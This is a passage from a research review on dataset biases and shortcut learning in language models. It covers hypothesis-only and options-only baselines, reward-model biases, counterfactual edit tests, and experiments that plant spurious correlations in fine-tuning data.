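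Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)). In a dataset with balanced labels, this gives the same ranking as p̂ alone, so rare words would fill the top of the list. They added 100 to every count to prevent this. Gardner and colleagues' test accounts for frequency directly and flagged many words the older method would have missed. The same test flags fairly few words in some datasets. In *CKBP v2* (2023), a set of commonsense statements for evaluating models, it flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

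Like information gain, these statistics don't distinguish biased features from legitimate ones. When Gardner and colleagues applied their test to phrases that could attach to either a verb or a noun, one of the strongest associations was for "of" after "have". In "have a cup of tea", "of" attaches to the noun, as it nearly always does in modern English, so a model ought to learn this rule.

Low information gain for single words can also be misleading. In the invented dataset, "sleeping" has an information gain of about 0.003 bits and "for" about 0.005 bits, assuming the other two labels are equally common among the examples with each word. Both are close to the zero that Sun and colleagues aim for, but a classifier that combines many such clues can label two thirds of SNLI correctly. Someone must also choose which features to count, which Du and colleagues' causal-guided active learning (CAL)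 tries to avoid by searching a model's own representations.

### Inflated scores, and the trouble with deleting examples

Gururangan and colleagues then asked how much the clues had contributed to published results. They called a test example "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it didn't, and tested three leading inference models of the time on both groups. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On one MNLI test set, it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on easy examples and 64.1% on hard ones.

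"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concluded that models relied heavily on clues in the hypothesis and that the field had overestimated its progress. Shortcuts probably don't explain all of the model's lower accuracy on the hard examples, which a word-counting classifier gets wrong, since those examples may be harder for other reasons too. The model's 72.7% accuracy on them is still far above chance, so it had learned something about how the two sentences relate.

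Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the easy examples can create new biases. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it would predict those labels instead. Deletion would also remove useful information, such as that a dog is an animal. The researchers instead suggested balancing the clues across the labels, the idea behind later work on rebalancing.

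### Instruction and preference data

Instruction data made from older research datasets, such as Wei and colleagues' collection, can inherit these biases. A template changes the words around a premise and a hypothesis but leaves both sentences and the label unchanged, so "sleeping" should still predict a contradiction just as well. Some biases also survive translation. In *AmericasNLI* (2021), an inference dataset in low-resource languages that derives from SNLI and MNLI, models that saw only the hypothesis averaged up to 44% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

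Mixing tasks adds another kind of clue. According to Song and colleagues, a model can learn associations between tasks, features and labels during instruction tuning, and may then need only information about the task to exploit them. For example, if a template occurs only with natural language inference data, the model could use its wording as a cue to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. An audit that pooled all the tasks could miss this, because negation might have little connection with the answers across the whole mixture.

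Chat data are harder to audit because an open-ended answer has no label to count. An auditor has to pick a property of the answer, such as its length or whether it is a refusal, and then look for features of the request that predict it. There is much less evidence on chat data than on inference datasets.

Many chat models are also trained on preference data, in which people or models have chosen the better of two responses to a prompt. A reward model learns from these choices to give each response a score r. The usual assumption is that response A is chosen over response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ converts any number into a probability. Any systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses can therefore help the reward model predict the choices. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, name length, an agreeable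 tone and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) as features that can correlate with people's choices without being what they want from a response.

The z-statistic also works for such pairs. If the longer response won in 600 of 1,000 pairs, z would be about 6.3 for p₀ = 0.5. But this wouldn't establish that length was a biased feature, since the longer responses may have won because they were more complete. Tone is even harder to audit because someone has to judge it first, and Ye and colleagues note that labels for such features are often hard to obtain.

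Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured five features that a program can compute: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They used these to divide RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models. The reward model FsfairX chose correctly in 95.1% of pairs where the better response was longer, but in only 77.9% where it was shorter. For exclamation marks, the figures were 90.8% and 71.1%. Another reward model, GRM, was almost equally accurate in both length groups, at 89.9% and 89.3%. But on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to style, GRM's accuracy was 86.7% when the better response had the more elaborate style and 45.7% when it had the plainer one.

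These figures describe the reward models and are only indirect evidence about their training data. A gap could come from a correlation in the preference pairs, the underlying language model, or how the reward model was built.

### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Multiple-choice benchmarks allow a similar test, in which a model sees the answer options but not the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) prompted four open language models with a few examples of the task, without further training. The models were tested on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, and beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, by up to 33 percentage points.

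To explain the results, they then tested whether the models had memorised the answers. They showed the question with four identical or blank options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Only one result beat the baseline, and only slightly. Judging each option separately did not fully account for the results either, which suggests that the models compared the options with one another. The models could also sometimes guess the question. In 43 cases, a model picked the correct option when answering its own guessed question, and one of the options did answer that question. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question matched the original in meaning.

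Training a model on the options reveals more clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without the question and tested it on held-out items:

| Benchmark | Options only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
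| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| GoldenSwag | 93% | 25% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder version of MMLU, with ten options instead of four, but a language model wrote the additional wrong options. Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options make the correct one easier to spot. Cleaning up HellaSwag to produce the GoldenSwag subset reduced the accuracy of models prompted with the options alone, but a model trained on the options scored 87% on HellaSwag and higher on GoldenSwag.

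More recent models can do well without such training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance when shown only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC this way. Reasoning before answering improved options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations, compared with more than two thirds of them when the model also saw the question.

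The models' written reasoning contained some shallow tricks. For a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model got the item wrong. More often, the reasoning involved recalling facts, ruling out false statements or working out the missing question. When models succeeded on ARC after guessing the question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they failed. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, but it is a good reason not to treat every options-only success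 as a shortcut.

### Why filtering a benchmark may not last

Benchmark builders often respond to such results by removing the questions that a model can answer without reading them. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tried this on 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each question, eight times in random orders, and removed the questions it answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, its options-only accuracy was 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same questions.

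Some models score above 25% only because they favour one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A for 92% of the questions, and A was the correct answer for 29% of them, so this position bias alone would give it a score of about 29%. It scored 29.2%. Ovcharov calculated the score that each model's position bias would produce and subtracted it from the model's actual score. The difference was close to zero for most models, but 26.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and 24.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

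Ovcharov found no evidence that the models had memorised the exam, although he had no equally strong model from before its publication to compare them with. A more likely explanation is that the wrong options often misstate the law. In one item about what a child under 14 may do independently, a wrong option replaces the legal phrase "minor everyday transactions" with "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the law can spot this error without seeing the question, so the item still tests legal knowledge, but not quite the knowledge it was supposed to test. The problem did not arise in LEXam, another legal benchmark, where options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

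Ovcharov's study is a single-author preprint about one exam, but its result matters for rebalancing because it distinguishes removing examples from removing clues. He contrasts it with work by Watson and colleagues on 33,158 British employment tribunal claims. They removed language that revealed the outcome instead of discarding cases, and prediction accuracy hardly fell.

### What options-only accuracy does to reported scores

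An options-only score can't simply be subtracted from a benchmark score. GPT-5.6 got 95.8% on a sample of Ovcharov's filtered questions when it could read them, and it may have properly answered many that it could also have guessed from the options. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model doesn't necessarily use such clues when it can see the question.

One study measured how often multiple choice gives credit for questions that a model can't answer in its own words. It compared Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice results with its free answers on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option but had not produced the right answer freely. When another language model compared the free answers with the correct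 ones, the agreement was 0.97 or higher. Lucky guesses and working backwards from the options probably explain part of the difference, so it does not measure dataset bias alone. Switching to free answers also changed the ranking of several models on other benchmarks.

For the same reason, a higher multiple-choice score after rebalancing is weak evidence of better generalisation unless the researchers also test the model with the questions removed.

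### Clues that an audit misses, and clues that a model ignores

A dataset can contain artefacts even when a partial-input baseline performs at chance. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by planting an exclusive-or-like pattern in SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Only the two words together determined the label, so a baseline that relied on the code word in one sentence could do no better than chance.

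They found a milder version of this problem in the original SNLI. A BERT-based classifier scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one of these errors, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy was crying. The noun doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but in similar training examples children were smiling at a camera, so "crying" was a contradiction.

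A model does not necessarily use every clue in its training data. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested models trained on complete MNLI examples, with the premises removed only at test time. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet scored between 35% and 36%, about the same as the majority baseline, while an older type of network scored 45%. Gururangan and colleagues' 54% result had established that the hypotheses contained usable clues, but these scores give no evidence that the three newer models used them.

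That result doesn't rule out shortcut learning in the newer models, because inputs without a premise are unlike anything in their training and the models may have given a default answer. A better test keeps both the premise and the hypothesis and changes only the suspected clue.

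## Tests of which shortcuts trained models use

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a trained model uses a shortcut. One is to score the model on a challenge set such as HANS or PAWS, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The other is a counterfactual test, which changes one feature of an input without changing the correct answer and measures whether the prediction changes. In a film review, for example, researchers could rewrite "I cannot forget this film" as "I will always remember this film" and check whether the model's probability for "negative" falls.

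The first design compares different texts, so a model may do worse on some simply because they are harder. The second compares two versions of the same text, but it only works if the edit does not change the meaning.

### Examples where the shortcut fails

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, used the first design in Shortcut Suite, a set of tests for chat models. The models they tested, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA2-Chat, are now several generations old. The tests start from 3,000 MNLI examples with equal numbers of each label, and cover six shortcuts:

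- Lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent are the three shortcuts in HANS, with 3,000 examples each. The subsequence shortcut assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its own words. The constituent shortcut assumes that it entails any complete phrase or clause within it, such as "the student waited" in "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited".
- For negation, a phrase such as "and green is not red" follows the MNLI hypothesis.
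- For position, a phrase such as "red is red" appears five times at the start or end of the premise or hypothesis.
- For style, a language model rewrites the premise in biblical English.

GPT-4 scored 85.6% on the original MNLI examples but 54.3% with the added negation. The extra text probably caused some of this drop by distracting the model, since the repeated phrases in the position test lowered its score to 67.4% without containing any negation. But the negation phrase lowered the score more despite appearing only once, and GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often, which is the error a negation shortcut would produce. Checking which wrong answers a model gives is therefore more informative than measuring accuracy alone.

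The suite has four measures besides accuracy. One is the model's stated confidence, which rarely fell below 60% and exceeded accuracy by more on the shortcut tests than on the original examples. Two others score the model's explanation for how close it is in meaning to the prompt and for consistency, meaning whether any of its steps contradict each other. The fourth is the average of these two scores. Most models had a consistency score below 50%, but another language inference model assigned these scores and may itself rely on shortcuts.

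### Model size and chain-of-thought

Yuan and colleagues used four kinds of prompt: the question alone (zero-shot), the question after three solved MNLI examples (few-shot), and versions of both that asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought). They concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason first. The table gives the accuracy of three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat on the HANS examples where the shortcut is wrong:

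| Prompt | Shortcut | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Lexical overlap | 40.0% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| | Subsequence | 46.4% | 6.0% | 53.8% |
| | Constituent | 25.4% | 0.8% | 34.9% |
| Few-shot | Lexical overlap | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% |
| | Subsequence | 59.5% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| | Constituent | 33.1% | 12.1% | 1.6% |
| Zero-shot with reasoning | Lexical overlap | 46.0% | 74.6% | 69.7% |
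| | Subsequence | 42.1% | 56.8% | 44.7% |
| | Constituent | 34.1% | 41.7% | 25.3% |

The few-shot results got worse with model size, but in the zero-shot tests the 70B model did at least as well as the 7B model on all three shortcuts. In the zero-shot tests of the newer LLaMA 3 family, the 70B model scored higher than the 8B model on lexical overlap (96.8% vs. 89.2%) but much lower on constituents (11.1% vs. 40.1%).

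Song and colleagues cite several other studies in which larger models were more prone to shortcuts. One explanation they mention is that larger models learn more from the examples in a prompt, including any misleading patterns. This would fit the few-shot results, where accuracy depended on the choice of examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 83.8% on non-entailed lexical-overlap items without examples, 38.7% after three MNLI examples and 90.3% after three examples of the same kind as the test items.

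Accuracy on these items alone can also be misleading. When LLaMA2-Chat-13B reasoned step by step, its accuracy on non-entailed constituent items rose from 0.8% to 41.7%, but its accuracy on the entailed items fell from 95.9% to 53.9%. The test has equal numbers of both, so overall accuracy stayed at about 48%, close to guessing. The model answered "entailment" less often, but did not get better at distinguishing entailed items from non-entailed ones. GPT-4's overall accuracy on the same test rose from 88% to 95%. On non-entailed subsequence items, though, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 73.5% to 61.3%.

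Some models also favour one answer whatever the input. With few-shot prompts, ChatGLM3-6B got every entailed HANS item right and every non-entailed one wrong, as it would if it were following the overlap shortcuts. But it scored 35.6% on the original MNLI examples, about what it would get by answering "entailment" every time. LLaMA2-Chat-70B had almost the same few-shot pattern on HANS but scored 57.8% on MNLI, so always giving the same answer cannot explain its results.

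### Newer models

More recent tests of this kind mostly use altered puzzles. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), eleven models solved 25 well-known logic puzzles almost perfectly but did worse than people on 149 altered versions, often repeating the solution to the original.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles so that the straightforward answer became correct. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred human participants scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones, so the altered riddles weren't simply harder.

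Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The errors on altered riddles probably come from famous riddles in the pretraining data rather than from a bias in instruction data. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the others, averaging 91% across original and altered riddles. The researchers ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

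*BrainBench* (2026) tests models on commonsense trick questions, including some models in reasoning mode. On questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored lowest of the models tested, at 47%, while the much older and smaller GPT-4o Mini scored highest, at 73%. Judging by the percentages, each category probably has only about 15 questions, which would make the gap about four questions.

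In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for correct answers to scientific questions that models had reached by guessing, trying out numbers or working backwards from an answer. They judged that models had done this for between 8.2% and 44.1% of frontier models' correct answers. This is another reason not to infer a model's method from its score, although it differs from using a rule based on a biased feature. As of October 2026, no published test for either problem seems to cover the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

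### Learning the answer format instead of the task

Instruction tuning can also raise a model's score without teaching it to follow instructions. Kung and Peng (2023) tested this in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* by altering the instructions before training. They used a collection of more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. They fine-tuned T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, and tested it on 119 tasks that were not in the training data.

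One experiment reduced each classification task's definition to a list of the permitted labels and removed the definitions of non-classification tasks altogether, during both training and testing. The model did almost as well as with the full definitions. Another experiment trained the model with worked examples that had the right format but wrong answers. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, but with 200 or more, correct examples gave slightly better results.

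To find out where the gains came from, Kung and Peng compared the model with a program that picks one of the permitted labels at random:

| Method | Correct answers on unseen classification tasks |
|---|---|
| T5-large before instruction tuning | 12.8% |
| After tuning on one item per task | 43% |
| After tuning on 200 items per task | 52% |
| Random choice among the permitted labels | 42.6% |

Tuning on a single item per task raised the share of answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%. Guessing among the permitted labels would account for about three quarters of the gain in score from 12.8% to 52%. Format errors can also hide a model's abilities. When the researchers restricted T0, another instruction-tuned model, to the permitted labels, its score rose from 34.0% to 51.3%.

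The experiments do not rule out that the models used information about what the tasks were. Each prompt in the first experiment still had two worked examples, from which a model could infer the task, and each prompt in the second still had the full definition. Misleading examples also lowered scores when they appeared at test time, so the examples did affect the tuned models' outputs.

The result also held for a larger model, LLaMA-7B, which got 59.2% of classification items right with full definitions and 56.6% with reduced ones. But Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned on varied instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, depended more on the definitions. Removing the definitions at test time lowered its score on text-generation tasks, which measures overlap with a reference answer, from 44.4 to 34.8. The researchers tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

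A model trained on rebalanced data may therefore score better on a new task only because more of its answers are in the right format. Tests on new tasks should report how many answers are valid and what random guessing among the valid answers would score.

### Editing the instruction

Models can also use the grammatical pattern of an instruction as a clue if it usually occurs with one topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested for this by separating an instruction's grammar from its meaning. In their example, the question "Where is Paris located?", with the answer "France", becomes "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" when the words around "Paris" are replaced with random ones of the same grammatical type. A model that still answers "France" may be responding to the pattern, or it may be sensibly guessing what the garbled question was supposed to ask,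 as a person might.

Their main test therefore compares instruction templates from the same subject area with templates from another. They took the templates from a later version of Wei and colleagues' instruction collection and replaced some words with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on classifying the sentiment of tweets with templates from the same area, but 0.48 with templates from another. On language inference, the scores were 0.61 and 0.46. The inference score of Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, fell only from 0.84 to 0.81.

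This is some evidence that instruction-tuned models rely on sentence patterns, but part of the gap may have other causes. Shaib and colleagues didn't know which templates each model had seen with which data, so they used each model's performance with the original templates as a guide. Choosing templates on which a model already does well could exaggerate its advantage on them. OLMo's score with same-area templates also dropped from 0.85 to 0.46 when antonyms replaced the synonyms, so the meaning of the instruction mattered too. Llama's results on tweets are hard to interpret because it did better with random words (0.83) than with synonyms (0.33).

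### Finding shortcuts and testing them with edits

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combined both designs in an automated procedure that doesn't need a person to name the biased features first. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two small classifiers that they had trained on MNLI. These models only choose among fixed labels and have had no instruction tuning, so the results don't carry over directly to chat models. The procedure has four stages:

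1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description.
2. A statistical test looks for links between each pattern and a label in 70% of the examples, then repeats the test on the other 30%. Only patterns that pass both times, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5, can go forward. On MNLI, this and the removal of near-duplicates reduced 625 candidates to 10.
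3. The procedure first checks whether the model gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the label. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without seeing the original one.
4. The code sorts the training data by label and by the presence or absence of each verified pattern. The procedure then draws equal numbers from each group for retraining.

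The measure in the third stage is the change in probability

Δp = p(y|x′) − p(y|x)

where x is the original example, x′ is the edited one and y is the label associated with the pattern. A pattern counts as a shortcut if Δp averages below −3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives a p-value under 0.01.

If Ravuru and Srivastava had relied on examples where the shortcut fails, they would have concluded that both models used all ten patterns, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Word overlap had the largest effects on BERT, with an average Δp of −11 to −15 points for entailment. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. RoBERTa also used both shortcuts, but three more specific patterns had little effect on it, such as a premise with "and" or "but" followed by a hypothesis with "never" or "always".

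The pattern that failed for both models combines "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest link to a label in the data, with an odds ratio of 10. The researchers take its failure as evidence that models don't necessarily use a strong correlation. That may be true, but the test had only 27 edited pairs for this pattern. The average effect on BERT was −7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that passed with about 75 pairs each, so the result does not rule out that BERT used the pattern.

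### What an edit can get wrong

A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited MNLI examples and found that 45 had clearly kept their label. The other five had borderline edits, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. A model that correctly classified the new pair would then lower its probability for "contradiction" and appear to have used a shortcut. In the worst case, if a tenth of the edits changed the label and each lowered the probability by 80 points, the average would fall by 8 points, about as much as it did for negation words.

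An edit can also make an example harder without changing its label. The edited examples all had the label associated with the pattern, so Δp falls whenever the model becomes less sure of the correct answer. Removing word overlap from an entailed pair, for example, requires the model to recognise synonyms or paraphrases. If it fails, the reason may be that it lacks this ability, rather than that it uses overlap as a shortcut. Rewriting the same examples without removing the pattern would show how much of the change comes from rewriting alone.

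Other errors make a shortcut look weaker than it is. In one edited example about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code that detects negation matches "can't", "not" and "no" but not "cannot", so it counted the negation as removed. GPT-4o also removed all four patterns in this example in a single edit. When several patterns disappear together, Δp measures their joint effect and can overstate the effect of each one.

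The results for sentiment are consistent with the idea that not every predictive word is a shortcut. The procedure found patterns in SST-2 and IMDB, such as the presence of "stupid" or "superb", and enough examples to test 13 of them on BERT, but none passed. The average change was −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB. Debiasing a model on the IMDB patterns did not help. For instance, retraining the final layer on balanced groups left accuracy at about 92% on IMDB, raised it from about 88% to 89% on SST-2, and lowered it from about 79% to 75% on tweets. These accuracies come from a single training run.

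Ravuru and Srivastava argue that sentiment words aren't shortcuts because they are how a review expresses its sentiment. But the edits don't show that BERT ignores these words, because each edit has to keep the review negative and so leaves other negative wording for the model to use. The selected patterns did not include plain negation, the standard example of a biased feature in reviews.

The procedure gave the opposite result for insults in a test for toxic comments, although the same argument should apply. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest effect of any pattern. Insults often make a comment toxic, so many people would not call this a shortcut. Other patterns on the list, such as mentions of religion or sexual orientation, are much better candidates.

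### Retraining on balanced groups

The verified MNLI patterns gave 2 × 3 = 6 groups each, for presence or absence and the three labels. Taking equal numbers from each group is a form of rebalancing by deletion, and makes each pattern uninformative within its own sample. The table shows the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa on HANS, where guessing would score 50%, and on SNLI, a transfer test set. The figures are averages over three training runs:

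| Training | BERT, HANS | BERT, SNLI | RoBERTa, HANS | RoBERTa, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| Fine-tuning on balanced groups | 56.8% | 79.6% | 76.7% | 84.2% |
| Weighted product of experts | 65.0% | 80.0% | 78.6% | 84.4% |

The largest gain on HANS, 12.58 points for BERT, came from the weighted product of experts rather than from balanced data alone. This method trains a small model only on the patterns and combines its predictions with the main model's during training, so that learning the same patterns reduces the main model's loss by less. It also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. With this method, BERT still got only 19% of the non-entailed subsequence items right. Neither method improved accuracy on SNLI by more than a fraction of a point.

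The best remedy also differed between the two test designs, so a smaller response to edits doesn't guarantee better answers on a challenge set. Fine-tuning BERT on balanced groups reduced the average size of Δp by 62%, compared with 52% for an unweighted product of experts, but the product of experts scored higher on HANS (63.8% against 56.8%). Retraining only BERT's final layer also reduced Δp by 62%, with no worthwhile gain on HANS.

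On toxic comments, retraining the final layer was the most effective method. It raised BERT's accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% on the worst-performing of 16 groups, defined by a comment's toxicity and the identity it mentions. Earlier work had reached 70.1% using hand-labelled groups.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested the MNLI models on two tasks the models had not been trained on. They turned each possible answer into a hypothesis and compared the probabilities of entailment. Most debiasing methods slightly lowered accuracy. After fine-tuning on balanced groups, both BERT and RoBERTa fell from 81.2% to 80.5% on sentiment. On news topics, BERT fell from 66.8% to 59.9%, while RoBERTa rose from 57.6% to 58.3%. BERT's news scores varied by several points between training runs, so that drop is uncertain, but the results provide no evidence that removing shortcuts from inference data helps with other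 tasks.

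## Experiments that plant a spurious correlation in fine-tuning data

Tests of a finished model can reveal a shortcut, but they rarely show which training data produced it. Researchers can investigate the cause by planting a correlation themselves. They prepare versions of a fine-tuning dataset that differ only in how often a chosen feature accompanies the right answer, train the same model on each, and test the resulting models on data where the feature doesn't help predict the answer. Any difference beyond the usual variation between training runs must come from the planted correlation. Natural data don't allow such a clean comparison, because nobody knows all the regularities in them and features such as word overlap vary with length, vocabulary and difficulty.

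Planted correlations are simpler than natural ones. They usually consist of a single word, format or style that a program or language model can add to thousands of examples, whereas natural datasets contain many weak, overlapping clues. These experiments can therefore show what fine-tuning is able to produce, but not how often real datasets produce it.

### Planted patterns in three tasks

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted nine patterns in data for three tasks: answering questions about a passage, solving school maths problems, and writing text that meets constraints such as a maximum sentence length. Each pattern affected 10% of the examples in one version of the data and 90% in another. They trained Llama chat models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using three methods:

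- Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each word of the correct response.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each response, and weighs gains and losses in a way that borrows from those two psychologists' theory of human decisions.

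Some patterns put an irrelevant element, such as a date, into the correct responses and kept it out of the incorrect ones. Others narrowed the range of training answers. In one maths dataset, for example, an extra division at the end of each affected problem brought the answer to between 1 and 5. The table shows average accuracy across the three model sizes, first with 10% and then with 90% of the examples affected:

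| Task and pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage: answers contain a keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Passage: answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Passage: answers come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Passage: the response is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
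| Maths: solutions contain a common word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Writing: vocabulary of three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

The other two patterns, both in the writing task, are uninformative because accuracy was close to zero in most conditions.

No method was consistently best. Supervised fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on passage questions, except when 90% of the training responses were "no answer", when it gave the lowest. On maths, DPO and KTO scored about 11 to 26 percentage points higher than supervised fine-tuning. On the writing task, DPO did best when 10% of the examples were affected, and KTO did best when 90% were.

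These gaps may not reflect resistance to shortcuts. The maths gap was already present when the pattern affected only 10% of the examples. Supervised fine-tuning also went through the data three times, versus once for the other methods, and changed the weights in larger steps, so DPO and KTO may have altered the models less. DPO's accuracy on passage questions stayed between 28% and 31% in all eight conditions, which would fit that explanation. Shuieh and colleagues give no scores for the original models or for training on clean data, so the explanation can't be checked.

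The largest drops came from patterns that changed which answer to give or where to find it. Adding a keyword or a date did almost no damage. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the correct responses, so a model can learn to imitate a date in them but not to use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that adds a needless date can still answer correctly, so accuracy would not reveal the habit. Of the planted patterns, the position of the answer is the closest to a biased feature in the input. A model that learned to ignore the start of a passage would miss some answers in the test, and supervised fine-tuning lost 12 points with this pattern.

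Larger models did not reliably do better. After supervised fine-tuning on data with 90% "no answer" responses, the 70B model scored 7.0%, compared with 13.3% for the 8B model and 12.2% for the 3B model. After KTO on the same data, the 70B model did best, at 31.2%, and the 8B model worst, at 6.9%. Each score comes from a single trained model, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Sentence patterns that go with a subject

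Shaib and colleagues planted a correlation between the grammar of a prompt and the kind of fact it asks for. Because they built the training set themselves, they knew which patterns went with which data, which they had not known for released models. They took facts about 10,225 subjects from a database based on Wikipedia and sorted them into 17 types, such as a place's country or a person's occupation. Each type had its own sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for instance, could take the form "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They kept the wording vague because a phrase such as "is located in" would reveal the subject area.

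They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on the resulting 21,606 examples. The table shows the share of correct answers for the instruction-tuned versions:

| Prompt | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual grammar, with synonyms | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Grammar from another subject area, with synonyms | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Usual grammar, with antonyms | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
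| Usual grammar, with random words | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Same meaning, different grammar | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Switching to another subject area's grammar lowered scores by about 50 points at every model size, while replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to associate grammar with subject area, and that this association could override the meaning of the prompt. Random words in the same grammatical pattern led to low scores, so the models apparently needed some familiar wording too.

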